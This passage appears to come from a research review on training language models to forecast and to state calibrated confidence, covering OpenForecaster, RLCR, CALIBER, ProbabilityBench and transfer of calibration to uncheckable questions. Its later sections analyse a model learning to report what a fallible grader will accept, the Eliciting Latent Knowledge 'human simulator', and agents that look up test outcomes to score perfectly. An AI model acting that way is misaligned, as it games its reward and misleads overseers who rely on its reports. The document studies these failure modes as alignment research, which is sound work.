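Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on the full set of questions. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model became so overconfident that it scored worse than if it had given every answer zero confidence. The second reward was the RLCR formula, which gives very little reward for a correct answer on a hard question. With it, the model replied "Unknown", with confidence near zero, to about 40 percent of questions. The third reward added a separate accuracy term, which cut these replies to about 4 percent. The model then made low-confidence guesses on hard questions, and its accuracy rose without worsening its Brier score.

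For the final model, the researchers used the third reward, added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and left out the division in GRPO that distorts proper scores. A small language model graded each answer by comparing it with the one from the article. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with more than 95 percent of its grades.

The test set had 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, from five outlets not used in the training set. OpenForecaster answered 33 percent correctly. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size, although some larger models were more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. OpenForecaster's calibration also improved on standard tests unrelated to forecasting.

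The choice of proper score made some difference in later work. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on news questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days and compared five scoring rules as rewards. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score and the best discrimination, while the logarithmic reward gave the lowest calibration error.

### Learning from a single outcome

Each event happens only once, so its outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was good. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. On the Brier score, a forecast of 70 percent does better than one of 60 percent by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it does not. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is small compared with the 0.20 difference between the two outcomes. The overseer would need about 340 independent questions of this kind for the average advantage to reach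 twice its standard error. If the overseer knew that the true chance was 70 percent, it could score both forecasts against that number and would need only one question to tell which was better.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, compared training on known answers with training on random outcomes, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small Qwen model for getting close to the right answer. For a second copy, Levy treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so that an answer of 70 became 100 with a 70 percent chance and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third copy only for writing its answer in the correct format. After 512 problems, the first copy was right about 75 percent of the time and the third about 67.5 percent. The copy trained on random outcomes averaged 65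 percent over several runs, no better than the copy rewarded only for format.

The same problem appeared when Levy trained models on real events, using resolved questions from two forecasting sites. The models ended up assigning every question a probability of 50 percent.

These results probably make outcome training look worse than it is. By the calculation above, 512 noisy outcomes are too few to correct errors of ten percentage points on many different kinds of question. Levy also kept the division in GRPO, and added a note in October 2026 saying that this weakens the outcome-based results. OpenForecaster, which used a hundred times as many questions and no division, did learn from single outcomes.

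Chandak and colleagues argue that open-ended questions reduce another kind of noise. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question has about an even chance of being right, but it will rarely guess the name of a prime minister. In a comparison with 20,000 questions of each type, open-ended training raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 19.3 to 22.4 percent and the Brier score (here, higher is better) from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on yes-or-no questions raised that score only to 0.004. But open-ended training alone did not help on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so part of the benefit may come from practising the format of the test. This is also a reason to doubt that the training transfers widely, since both sets of questions were about current events.

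Levy's solution was to replace the outcome with the current price on a prediction market, which serves as the crowd's probability estimate. After training on 512 markets, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on prices removes most of the noise, but the model learns to predict what other forecasters think and will copy any mistakes they share.

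### Learning to search for evidence

OpenForecaster is given its news extracts, whereas Afifi and colleagues trained a model to search for its own evidence. They used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and trained it on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, the model could make up to three web searches and use tools to read pages and retrieve financial data. The reward was one minus the Brier penalty.

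On 265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 percent of the cost. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the trained model and every leading model tested, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as a win over those models. The market price, which the models could not see, scored 0.189, so there was useful information to find. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those where the market's probability was between 10 and 90 percent.

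Calibration improved more clearly, with ECE falling from 0.185 to 0.128. But the untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79 percent of the questions, so the two figures cover somewhat different sets. Training also cut the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues see this as greater discipline, since the model repeated fewer searches that had returned nothing.

### How the best systems compare with people

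By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

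The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, draws a similar conclusion from its own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, objects to this and points to another ForecastBench leaderboard, where superforecasters lead the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions taken from markets. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the old baseline is fair, and the institute raises it too.

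Market prices are still harder to match. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events, and all 12 did worse than the market. On a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498.

These contests show that AI systems can give useful probabilities for questions that nobody can yet answer, at least when the answer is a few months away. They don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes, because the leading systems also combine several models and search the web.

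### How answers leak into training

Backtesting works only if the model has no access to the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the material given to the model includes information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model already learned the outcome in pretraining. Either kind lets the model earn reward by finding or remembering the answer. The model would then learn to express the high confidence that suits a known fact, and would do the same in real forecasts.

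OpenForecaster's training data may contain both kinds of leakage. Its starting model, Qwen3, has no published cutoff date. When asked for one, it usually answers October 2023 or June 2024. But its developers released it in April 2025, so its pretraining data may cover some of the 2024 events in OpenForecaster's training set. News outlets also report some events late. When Chandak and colleagues looked up the true dates for their draft test questions, about 30 percent were more than a month away from the assigned date. For those questions, an extract from a month before the assigned date could already contain the answer. They corrected the dates in the test set but not in the training set, because of the cost. The test results are therefore fairly safe from leakage, but the training may have been less effective as a result.

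Strict filtering can also leave a model with only old evidence. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed search results dated after the forecast, and had a second model, Claude Haiku, reject anything that still seemed to reveal the outcome. In one published example, the model was forecasting whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The filter rejected the first two pages the model tried to open, and one of the model's searches returned a single article, from August 2024. A model trained under such conditions practices forecasting from stale evidence, which is a different skill from weighing current news. This may also help explain why the models did so much worse than the market.

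### Which questions get answers

Training questions are an unrepresentative sample of what people want to know about the future. In OpenForecaster's training data, 45 percent of the answers are people's names and another 20 percent are locations. The rule against numerical answers removed more than half of the remaining questions, including any about the size of a budget or the number of casualties. Of the Polymarket questions that Afifi and colleagues used, 40 percent were about politics and 34 percent about cryptocurrency and finance. *Forecast-Dojo* kept only events with plenty of trading and enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it excludes the obscure questions where a model most needs to recognise that it has little evidence.

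Writing a question from an article that reports its answer creates a subtler bias. One of OpenForecaster's questions is who will give Harvard one week to hand over records on its exchange visitors by 23 July 2025. The question assumes that somebody will make this demand, because somebody did. A person forecasting in advance would first have to estimate whether anyone would. The model gets little practice at this, since only the 2,000 Metaculus questions train it to predict whether something will happen. A model could therefore be badly calibrated about whether anyone will do something, even if it is well calibrated about who will do it.

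### Rare and distant events

Many of the most important forecasts concern unlikely events, such as a pandemic starting in a given year. The Brier score barely rewards a model for getting these right, since saying 2 percent for an event with a 1 percent chance worsens the average score by only 0.0001. Checking these forecasts by counting outcomes is also slow, because it takes about 400 independent questions to tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance with reasonable confidence, and about 4,000 to tell one in a thousand from two in a thousand.

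There are fewer independent questions than there appear to be. A thousand questions about the effects of one election all depend on who won, so a model that guessed the winner correctly may look far better at forecasting than it is. In *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues add up a model's scores for forecasts made on several dates before the same event resolves. That gives the model more feedback on how to revise a forecast, but it doesn't increase the number of outcomes the model learns from.

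The cutoff shortcut also limits how far ahead a model can practise. The gap between a model's cutoff and the present is usually a year or two at most, so backtesting a ten-year forecast would require a model that had read nothing from the past ten years. Chandak and colleagues wanted 20,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold, where many questions resolve slowly, so they had to go back five years, well before their model's likely cutoff. The models they tested became gradually less accurate over even a few months, from questions that resolved in May 2025 to those that resolved in August.

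For more distant questions, they could check only whether the model's forecasts were consistent with each other. They used the questions by Paleka and colleagues that run to 2028. The main text of their paper reports improvements of 44 and 19 percent on two measures of inconsistency, but the appendix gives 15 and 4 percent. The appendix figures are safer because they match the averages of the ten individual checks. One basic check is whether the probabilities given to a claim and its opposite add up to 100 percent. OpenForecaster did worse on it after training, by 46 percent on one measure and 37 percent on the other, so training on short-term outcomes did not reliably teach the model even this simple rule for long-term ones.

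### When a forecast changes the event

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and events as an open problem in the field.

A bank run is a simple example. Suppose depositors read the model's forecast, and the chance that the bank fails is 10 percent plus 0.8 times the probability the model announces. A forecast of 50 percent makes the true chance 50 percent, so it is the only accurate forecast available. These are the expected Brier penalties for three possible forecasts:

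| Forecast | Chance of failure | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast scores worst of the three. Training on outcomes like this would teach the model to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Backtesting avoids this problem because the events are over before the model makes its forecast. Live training can have the same problem if people act on the forecasts.

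### Questions that never resolve

Some questions about the future never get an answer. If a city cuts its police budget, nobody will see how much crime there would have been if it had kept the money. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts, which resolve only if their condition comes true, from causal forecasts, which are about the effect of the condition. No single outcome can settle a causal forecast. For example, if the Democrats win an election and the economy then does badly, the economy may have been failing already, and that may be why they won.

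Skill at ordinary forecasting does not automatically carry over to these questions. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This gives them outcomes for both branches and enough repetitions to estimate the true probabilities. They can use the game to measure how much harder causal questions are than ordinary ones when everything else is the same, but a model that forecasts the game well may not be equally good at questions about police budgets.

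### Conjectures settled in 2026

Two famous questions in mathematics and computer science became checkable in the autumn of 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for the standard logic problem 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on problems with n variables. In October, OpenAI released a faster algorithm with a computer-checked proof. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

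A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

An overseer can now score the probabilities that models with earlier cutoffs give to these statements. The labels are better than news labels because a proof checker does not depend on opinion or late reporting.

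Experts had mostly expressed their views without giving probabilities. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists "will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". That prediction is hard to score because "the near future" may or may not include ten years. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams did publish probabilities, including a 20 percent chance that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow replied on Computational Complexity (2018) that this was nearly 20 points too high. Neither has been proved right, because the question is still open.

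According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so its proof gives that forecast a Brier penalty of 0.95², or about 0.90. One miss proves little, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. These errors were about the date of a proof, and forecasters who made them could still have been right that the hypothesis was true.

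Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on the question's wording. On Metaculus (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI solution to a Millennium Problem. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge worked alongside Claude and released the proof as code, so the proof might not count.

Even thousands of settled conjectures would make a biased training set. Fortnow pointed out in 2018 that showing a problem is easy takes one algorithm, whereas showing it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. A false claim that some problem is hard is therefore much more likely to be settled soon than a true one. Suppose 90 of 100 such claims are true, and AI systems refute five of the ten false ones and prove three of the 90 true ones. Only three of the eight settled claims are true, so a model trained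 on them would learn to assign such claims a probability of about 38 percent. Of the 92 claims still open, 87 are true, or about 95 percent.

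## Does calibration learned on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

An overseer who can't check the answers to some questions can train a model on questions with known answers and hope the calibration carries over. In experiments, some of it does, but less as the questions get harder. The experiments don't show what the model has learned to report, because two different rules fit the training data equally well.

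### Two rules that earn the same reward

A model trained on checkable questions might learn to report either the chance that its answer is right or the chance that the grader will mark it right. If the grader is reliable, these chances are equal, so both ways of reporting earn the same reward on every training question. The two chances differ only where the grader makes mistakes.

More data of the same kind does not help, since a million reliably graded questions say no more about the difference than ten do. Unreliable labels make things worse. Suppose the grader shares a popular misconception on 1 percent of the training questions, and the model can recognise these. On each of them the model's answer has a 10 percent chance of being right but a 90 percent chance of being marked right. The expected Brier penalties are:

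- honest rule (report 10 percent): 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73
- grader rule (report 90 percent): 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

Honesty lowers the model's reward by an average of 0.0064 per question across all the training questions. The loss is small, but every grading error the model can predict pushes it away from honesty, and no part of the reward counteracts this.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in its usual place. The AI's internal prediction would include the theft, but the video would look normal. To extract that prediction, the developers train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from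 the AI's internal state. They can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label.

The report describes two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the AI's own prediction into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the reporters gave probabilities, both could be perfectly calibrated on every case the developers had labelled.

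Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a training method that would avoid the human simulator even in the worst case, and they find a counterexample to each method they consider. They do not argue that training would usually produce the human simulator.

### Which rule would training teach?

One reason to expect the model to learn the honest rule is that it may already have most of what that rule requires. Lin and colleagues projected GPT-3's internal representations of questions paired with its own answers onto two dimensions, and found that right and wrong answers were reasonably well separated even before any calibration training. If the model already has such a signal, training only has to connect it to the words the model writes, whereas the grader rule also requires the model to represent the grader.

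The honest rule is also simpler when the graders vary. Suppose a program checks the mathematics, a second model marks the trivia, and events settle the forecasts. A model following the honest rule can report the chance that it is right in all three cases, while a model following the grader rule has to learn how each grader fails.

Lin and colleagues also argue that GPT-3 could not have become calibrated by copying human confidence, because its abilities differ from people's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at questions like "2 × 3 × 7 = ?". They conclude that a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. This is a good argument against imitation, but it does not rule out the grader rule, because a grader of arithmetic is always right.

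Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out, however, that the honest rule may not stay simple. A direct translator has to map the AI's concepts onto human ones, which gets harder the more the AI's understanding of the world differs from ours. A human simulator stays about the same size however capable the AI becomes. A preference for simple solutions could therefore favour the simulator in the most advanced systems, whose answers people are least able to check. Language models are also trained extensively to predict what people will say, which could favour the simulator too.

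Experimental evidence also suggests that trained confidence comes largely from judging a question and its answer as an outside grader would, more than from self-knowledge. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained language models on graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right.

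A model can learn to estimate fairly well whether an answer is correct without judging the answer at all. In a control experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training set with incorrect ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could predict the label. The resulting model performed about as well as a simple probe on the activations, though clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to someone who speaks only English but has a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. That person can guess how reliable the friend is in any language on the record, but the record doesn't help with other languages. Uncheckable questions are like those other languages, because the training set has no correctness labels for them.

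### When the subject changes

The earliest results on new subjects were encouraging. Kapoor and colleagues trained confidence estimates on about 20,000 graded questions from 16 collections, with almost none from the social sciences, and tested them on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. The estimates were about as good on social science as elsewhere. Training on about 1,000 graded examples beat methods without training and worked almost as well as using all 20,000. Penalizing departures from the model's original predictions also helped, cutting average ECE across six models from 0.299 to 0.108.

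Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the usual accuracy reward, and tested it on six sets of questions unlike those in HotpotQA. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the accuracy reward alone and 0.40 for the untrained model. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.50 and 0.54 respectively. Results for OLMo-2-7B were similar, with an ECE of 0.20 after RLCR and 0.48 without it.

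Results vary widely across the six sets, which the averages don't show. The table below lists the sets from easiest to hardest. The last column is the Brier score from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

| Questions | RLCR accuracy | ECE, untrained | ECE, right-or-wrong | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
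| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

RLCR's calibration was best on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was closest to the 62.1 percent it had reached on HotpotQA. TriviaQA was also the only set where it clearly beat the constant. Its calibration was worst at the two ends of the table. If the model was mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident on each set, as the Brier scores suggest, its average confidence stayed between about 46 and 66 percent while its accuracy ranged from 12 to 91 percent. It seems to have kept a typical level of confidence from training and adjusted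 it too little.

That comparison is harsh, because nobody would know the right constant for a set of uncheckable questions. RLCR's confidence still helped pick out the right answers, with an AUROC above 0.5 on all six sets and above 0.7 on four. On CommonsenseQA, the right-or-wrong model was well calibrated by accident, because it gave 85 to 100 percent confidence to everything and happened to be right about nine times in ten.

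Training on mathematics transferred a little less well. Average ECE on five other datasets was 0.25, against 0.49 with the right-or-wrong reward, and AUROC was 0.60. Adding a round of supervised training before RL lowered ECE to 0.18, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9 percent with plain RLCR to 43.8 percent. Damani and colleagues found that this model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Telling it in the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8 percent.

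### Same score in training, different results elsewhere

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) changed what the model learns to estimate. Their model states its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. Training compares the first confidence with the share of sampled responses to that question that were right, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. They trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and retrained RLCR in the same set-up. As a control, they trained a version of CALIBER with the two targets swapped. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer.

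| Questions | Model size | CALIBER accuracy | Right-or-wrong | RLCR | CALIBER | Targets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 7B | 78% | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Mathematics, as in training | 30B | 82% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.128 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
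| GPQA | 30B | 58% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.529 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 5% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

The GPQA and TriviaQA results are the strongest evidence that calibration can survive a change of subject. On GPQA, the 30B model's error was about as low as on the mathematics it had trained on, and its Brier score of 0.205 beat the 0.244 that a constant would have earned. (GPQA here means a subset of only 198 questions, so the exact figures are rough.)

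The two 7B versions of CALIBER matter more for the overseer. The swapped version was, if anything, slightly better calibrated on mathematics, but its error on SimpleQA was nearly twice as large as the other version's. An overseer who could check only mathematics would have had no reason to prefer the version that did better on SimpleQA.

Another method in the comparison, which asks for confidence only before the answer, shows the same problem more clearly. With the 30B model, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost exactly CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, so it was giving nearly the same confidence to every problem. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.756. A model can achieve a low calibration error on checkable questions either by judging each answer or by learning its average accuracy, which changes with the questions.

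Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER does better because the early estimate makes the model judge how hard a question is before it commits to a line of reasoning. They have not tested this directly. Outside mathematics, the 7B model raised its confidence by about 5 points on average after a right answer and lowered it by about 4 after a wrong one, so its final confidence was usually close to its early estimate.

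### When the questions get harder

The increase in difficulty probably matters most, since many questions are uncheckable because they are hard. The clearest warning comes from SimpleQA, where even CALIBER's average confidence was about 35 percent for the 7B model and 45 percent for the 30B model, although only 5 percent of their answers were right. Their Brier scores were 0.163 and 0.214, worse than the 0.05 they would have scored by giving 5 percent confidence every time.

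*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* looks at difficulty more directly, using corrections applied after training. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) measured a model's raw confidence as the average probability it gave to the words of its final answer. They then used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve that converts raw confidence into observed accuracy. They fitted one curve on GSM8K and another on GSMHard, a set of harder problems of the same kind, and applied each curve to the other set. These are the approximate errors.

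| Model | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | Corrected from the other set | Corrected from the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 35% | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | 70% | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 82% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 94% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

An overseer would usually have labels for the easier questions, and corrections fitted on those helped on the harder ones, but not much. The curve fitted on GSM8K removed about a third of Llama's calibration error on GSMHard and about a tenth of Qwen's, whereas curves fitted on GSMHard itself removed 90 and 74 percent. This is probably because both models were nearly certain of almost every answer on both sets. When Llama is nearly certain on GSM8K, it is right about 82 percent of the time, so the curve lowers its confidence to around that level, which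 is still far above its 35 percent accuracy on GSMHard.

When transferred from hard questions to easy ones, the curve lowered Llama's confidence in answers that were mostly right, and Llama's error doubled. A second, simpler type of correction also raised Llama's error but lowered Qwen's very slightly, so transfer in this direction increased error in three of the four combinations of model and correction. The corrections also depended on the model. Applying Qwen's GSM8K curve to Llama on the same problems raised Llama's error by 0.46.

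The error can be even larger when the labelled questions are so easy that the model almost never fails. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) collected 1,000 easy science and common-sense questions that each of three models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether an answer would be right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe that used activations from before the answer had an ECE of 0.07 on another easy science test. On GPQA, where the model got 25 percent right, the ECE was 0.73, so the probe's average confidence was close to 98 percent. Its training data contained very few failures, and it had not learned to detect them.

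To address this, the researchers make the model fail on easy questions. One method is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network while the model answers, so it makes more mistakes. They train the probe with dropout on, then use it with dropout off. On GPQA, this cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.73 to 0.28, and from 0.55 to 0.18 for a probe that read the activations after the answer. The Brier score improved in 11 of 12 combinations of model, test and probe position.

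Most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. AUROC fell in six of the 12 cases, and even Llama's best Brier score on GPQA, 0.227, was worse than the 0.186 from a constant confidence of 25 percent. The method also did harm on easy questions. Phi-4 got 98 percent of the easy science test right, but the error of its after-answer probe rose from 0.01 to 0.18. On GPQA, the method barely helped Gemma-3-12B, whose ECE stayed above 0.5. Another version, which trains the model to do worse on selected easy questions, did less harm on the easy test but usually helped less on the hard ones.

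### When the type of question changes

GPT-3 stayed moderately calibrated when Lin and colleagues changed the type of arithmetic problem, and superficial cues such as the size of the numbers could not explain this.

Kapoor and colleagues trained confidence estimates on multiple-choice questions and tested them on the same exam with the options removed, then did the reverse. When they adjusted the language model itself, the estimates were almost as good in the new format as in the one used for training. A probe on an unchanged model did not transfer from multiple choice to open answers, which is the harder direction. This is a reason for caution about probes in general, because uncheckable questions are rarely multiple choice.

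OpenForecaster involves a much larger change between training and test questions. Chandak and colleagues trained it on questions made from the news, then tested it on settled facts using SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across many subjects. They report better calibration on all three, without giving the model any news extracts, which suggests that some of what it learned was not specific to current events.

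A simpler explanation is that the model may just have learned to state lower confidence, because forecasting is hard and the training had corrected severe overconfidence. That alone would improve calibration on SimpleQA. AUROC on the three tests would help distinguish a general lowering of confidence from better judgement, but the main results are about calibration.

A model's confidences can also become inconsistent with each other when the questions change, as happened with RLCR. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100 percent. The totals clustered around 100 percent on HotpotQA but went above it on unfamiliar questions, although by less than with the right-or-wrong reward.

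### When there is no answer

Kapoor and colleagues tested models on questions with no known answer using SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. The trained models were calibrated on the answerable questions and were less confident than untrained models on the unanswerable ones. Nobody had labelled the unanswerable questions for them in training, so their lower confidence was evidence of transfer.

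Low confidence is the right response to such a question, but it does not tell the reader why the model is unsure. A model that gives its answer a 20 percent chance of being correct may lack the facts, or the question may have no correct answer. To distinguish these cases, the model would need to also give the probability that the question has a correct answer, and Kapoor and colleagues do not train it to do this.

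Hager and colleagues found that uncertainty about unanswerable questions and uncertainty about hard questions that do have answers do not substitute for each other in training. Unanswerable questions are appealing for training because even the best model must fail on them and nobody has to find the answers, but probes trained on them did not get better at recognising hard, answerable questions.

### Testing against exact probabilities

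All the tests so far compare a stated probability with a single right-or-wrong mark. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds in which they can calculate the correct probability for every case. A model reads a short memo and estimates the chance of an outcome, such as a journal accepting a paper or a company defaulting on its debts. The memo leaves out some of the facts that decide the outcome, so the correct probability reflects the uncertainty that even an ideal reader would have.

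The simplest world is about a leak. An AI worker creates file names from random letters, and half the time it secretly replaces the letter at a fixed position with a confidential one. The memo narrows the confidential letter down to a group of m letters. If the letter at that position belongs to the group, the probability of a leak is

(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m).

With a group of eight letters, the correct probability is 26/34, or 76.5 percent. A model that gives 95 percent is 18.5 percentage points too high, whether or not there was a leak in that case.

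Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and used KL divergence to measure how far each stated probability was from the correct one. A perfect answer has a KL of 0. For an event with a true chance of 50 percent, a KL of 0.20 corresponds to saying about 79 percent, and a KL of 0.41 to saying about 87 percent. Of the three worlds tested, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other two.

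More labelled examples did not always help. In the peer-review world, going from 0 to 50 examples improved the average KL of Jev, a model built for making decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203, but worsened that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna also did best without examples in the leak world, although examples improved both models on company defaults. The examples came from the same world as the test, so a failure to transfer between worlds can't explain Luna's worse results. However, the examples were in the prompt, and training on thousands of labels might work differently.

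In another experiment, which comes close to the grader rule, Dai and colleagues let AI agents write prediction programs and gave some of them access to the labelled test cases. Those with access could reach 100 percent accuracy, often because their programs looked up the outcomes. Their predictions were on average worse than the best possible from the memos when scored against the correct probabilities, but a score based only on the marks would have ranked them as perfect.

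*ProbabilityBench* does not test whether calibration carries over from training, because nobody trained a model in one world and tested it in another. The benchmark would suit that experiment well because its worlds differ in subject, each comes in three levels of uncertainty, and a few hundred cases would give a much clearer result than the same number of ordinary questions.

### Hiding the answers from the trainer

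Every result in this section comes from questions with known answers, because measuring calibration requires them. The experiments therefore show calibration transferring between checkable questions that differ in subject, difficulty or type, and are evidence about uncheckable questions only by analogy.

They also cannot distinguish the honest rule from the grader rule. The grader was a program, or a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, and it was reliable in both training and the test, so a model that had learned to predict the grader would have passed as easily as an honest one.

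A better experiment uses questions with known answers but treats them as uncheckable during training. The trainer gets either labels for only the easy questions or verdicts from an overseer who makes realistic mistakes. The trainer chooses the method, the settings and when to stop training without seeing any true labels for the hard questions. An evaluator who has the true answers then scores the finished model.

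The most informative cases are those where the overseer is wrong. Take false claims that the overseer accepts, and suppose the model's own information supports a probability of 20 percent, while the chance of the overseer's approval is 90 percent:

| What the model learned | Report | Brier penalty against the truth | Brier penalty against the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
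| Grader rule | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The evaluator also needs to know what probability the model's information supports, because an honest model that shares the overseer's misconception would also give 90 percent. The evaluator can check this by training a second copy of the model on the true labels. If that copy gives these claims about 20 percent on questions it has not seen, the original model had the information to give a lower probability.

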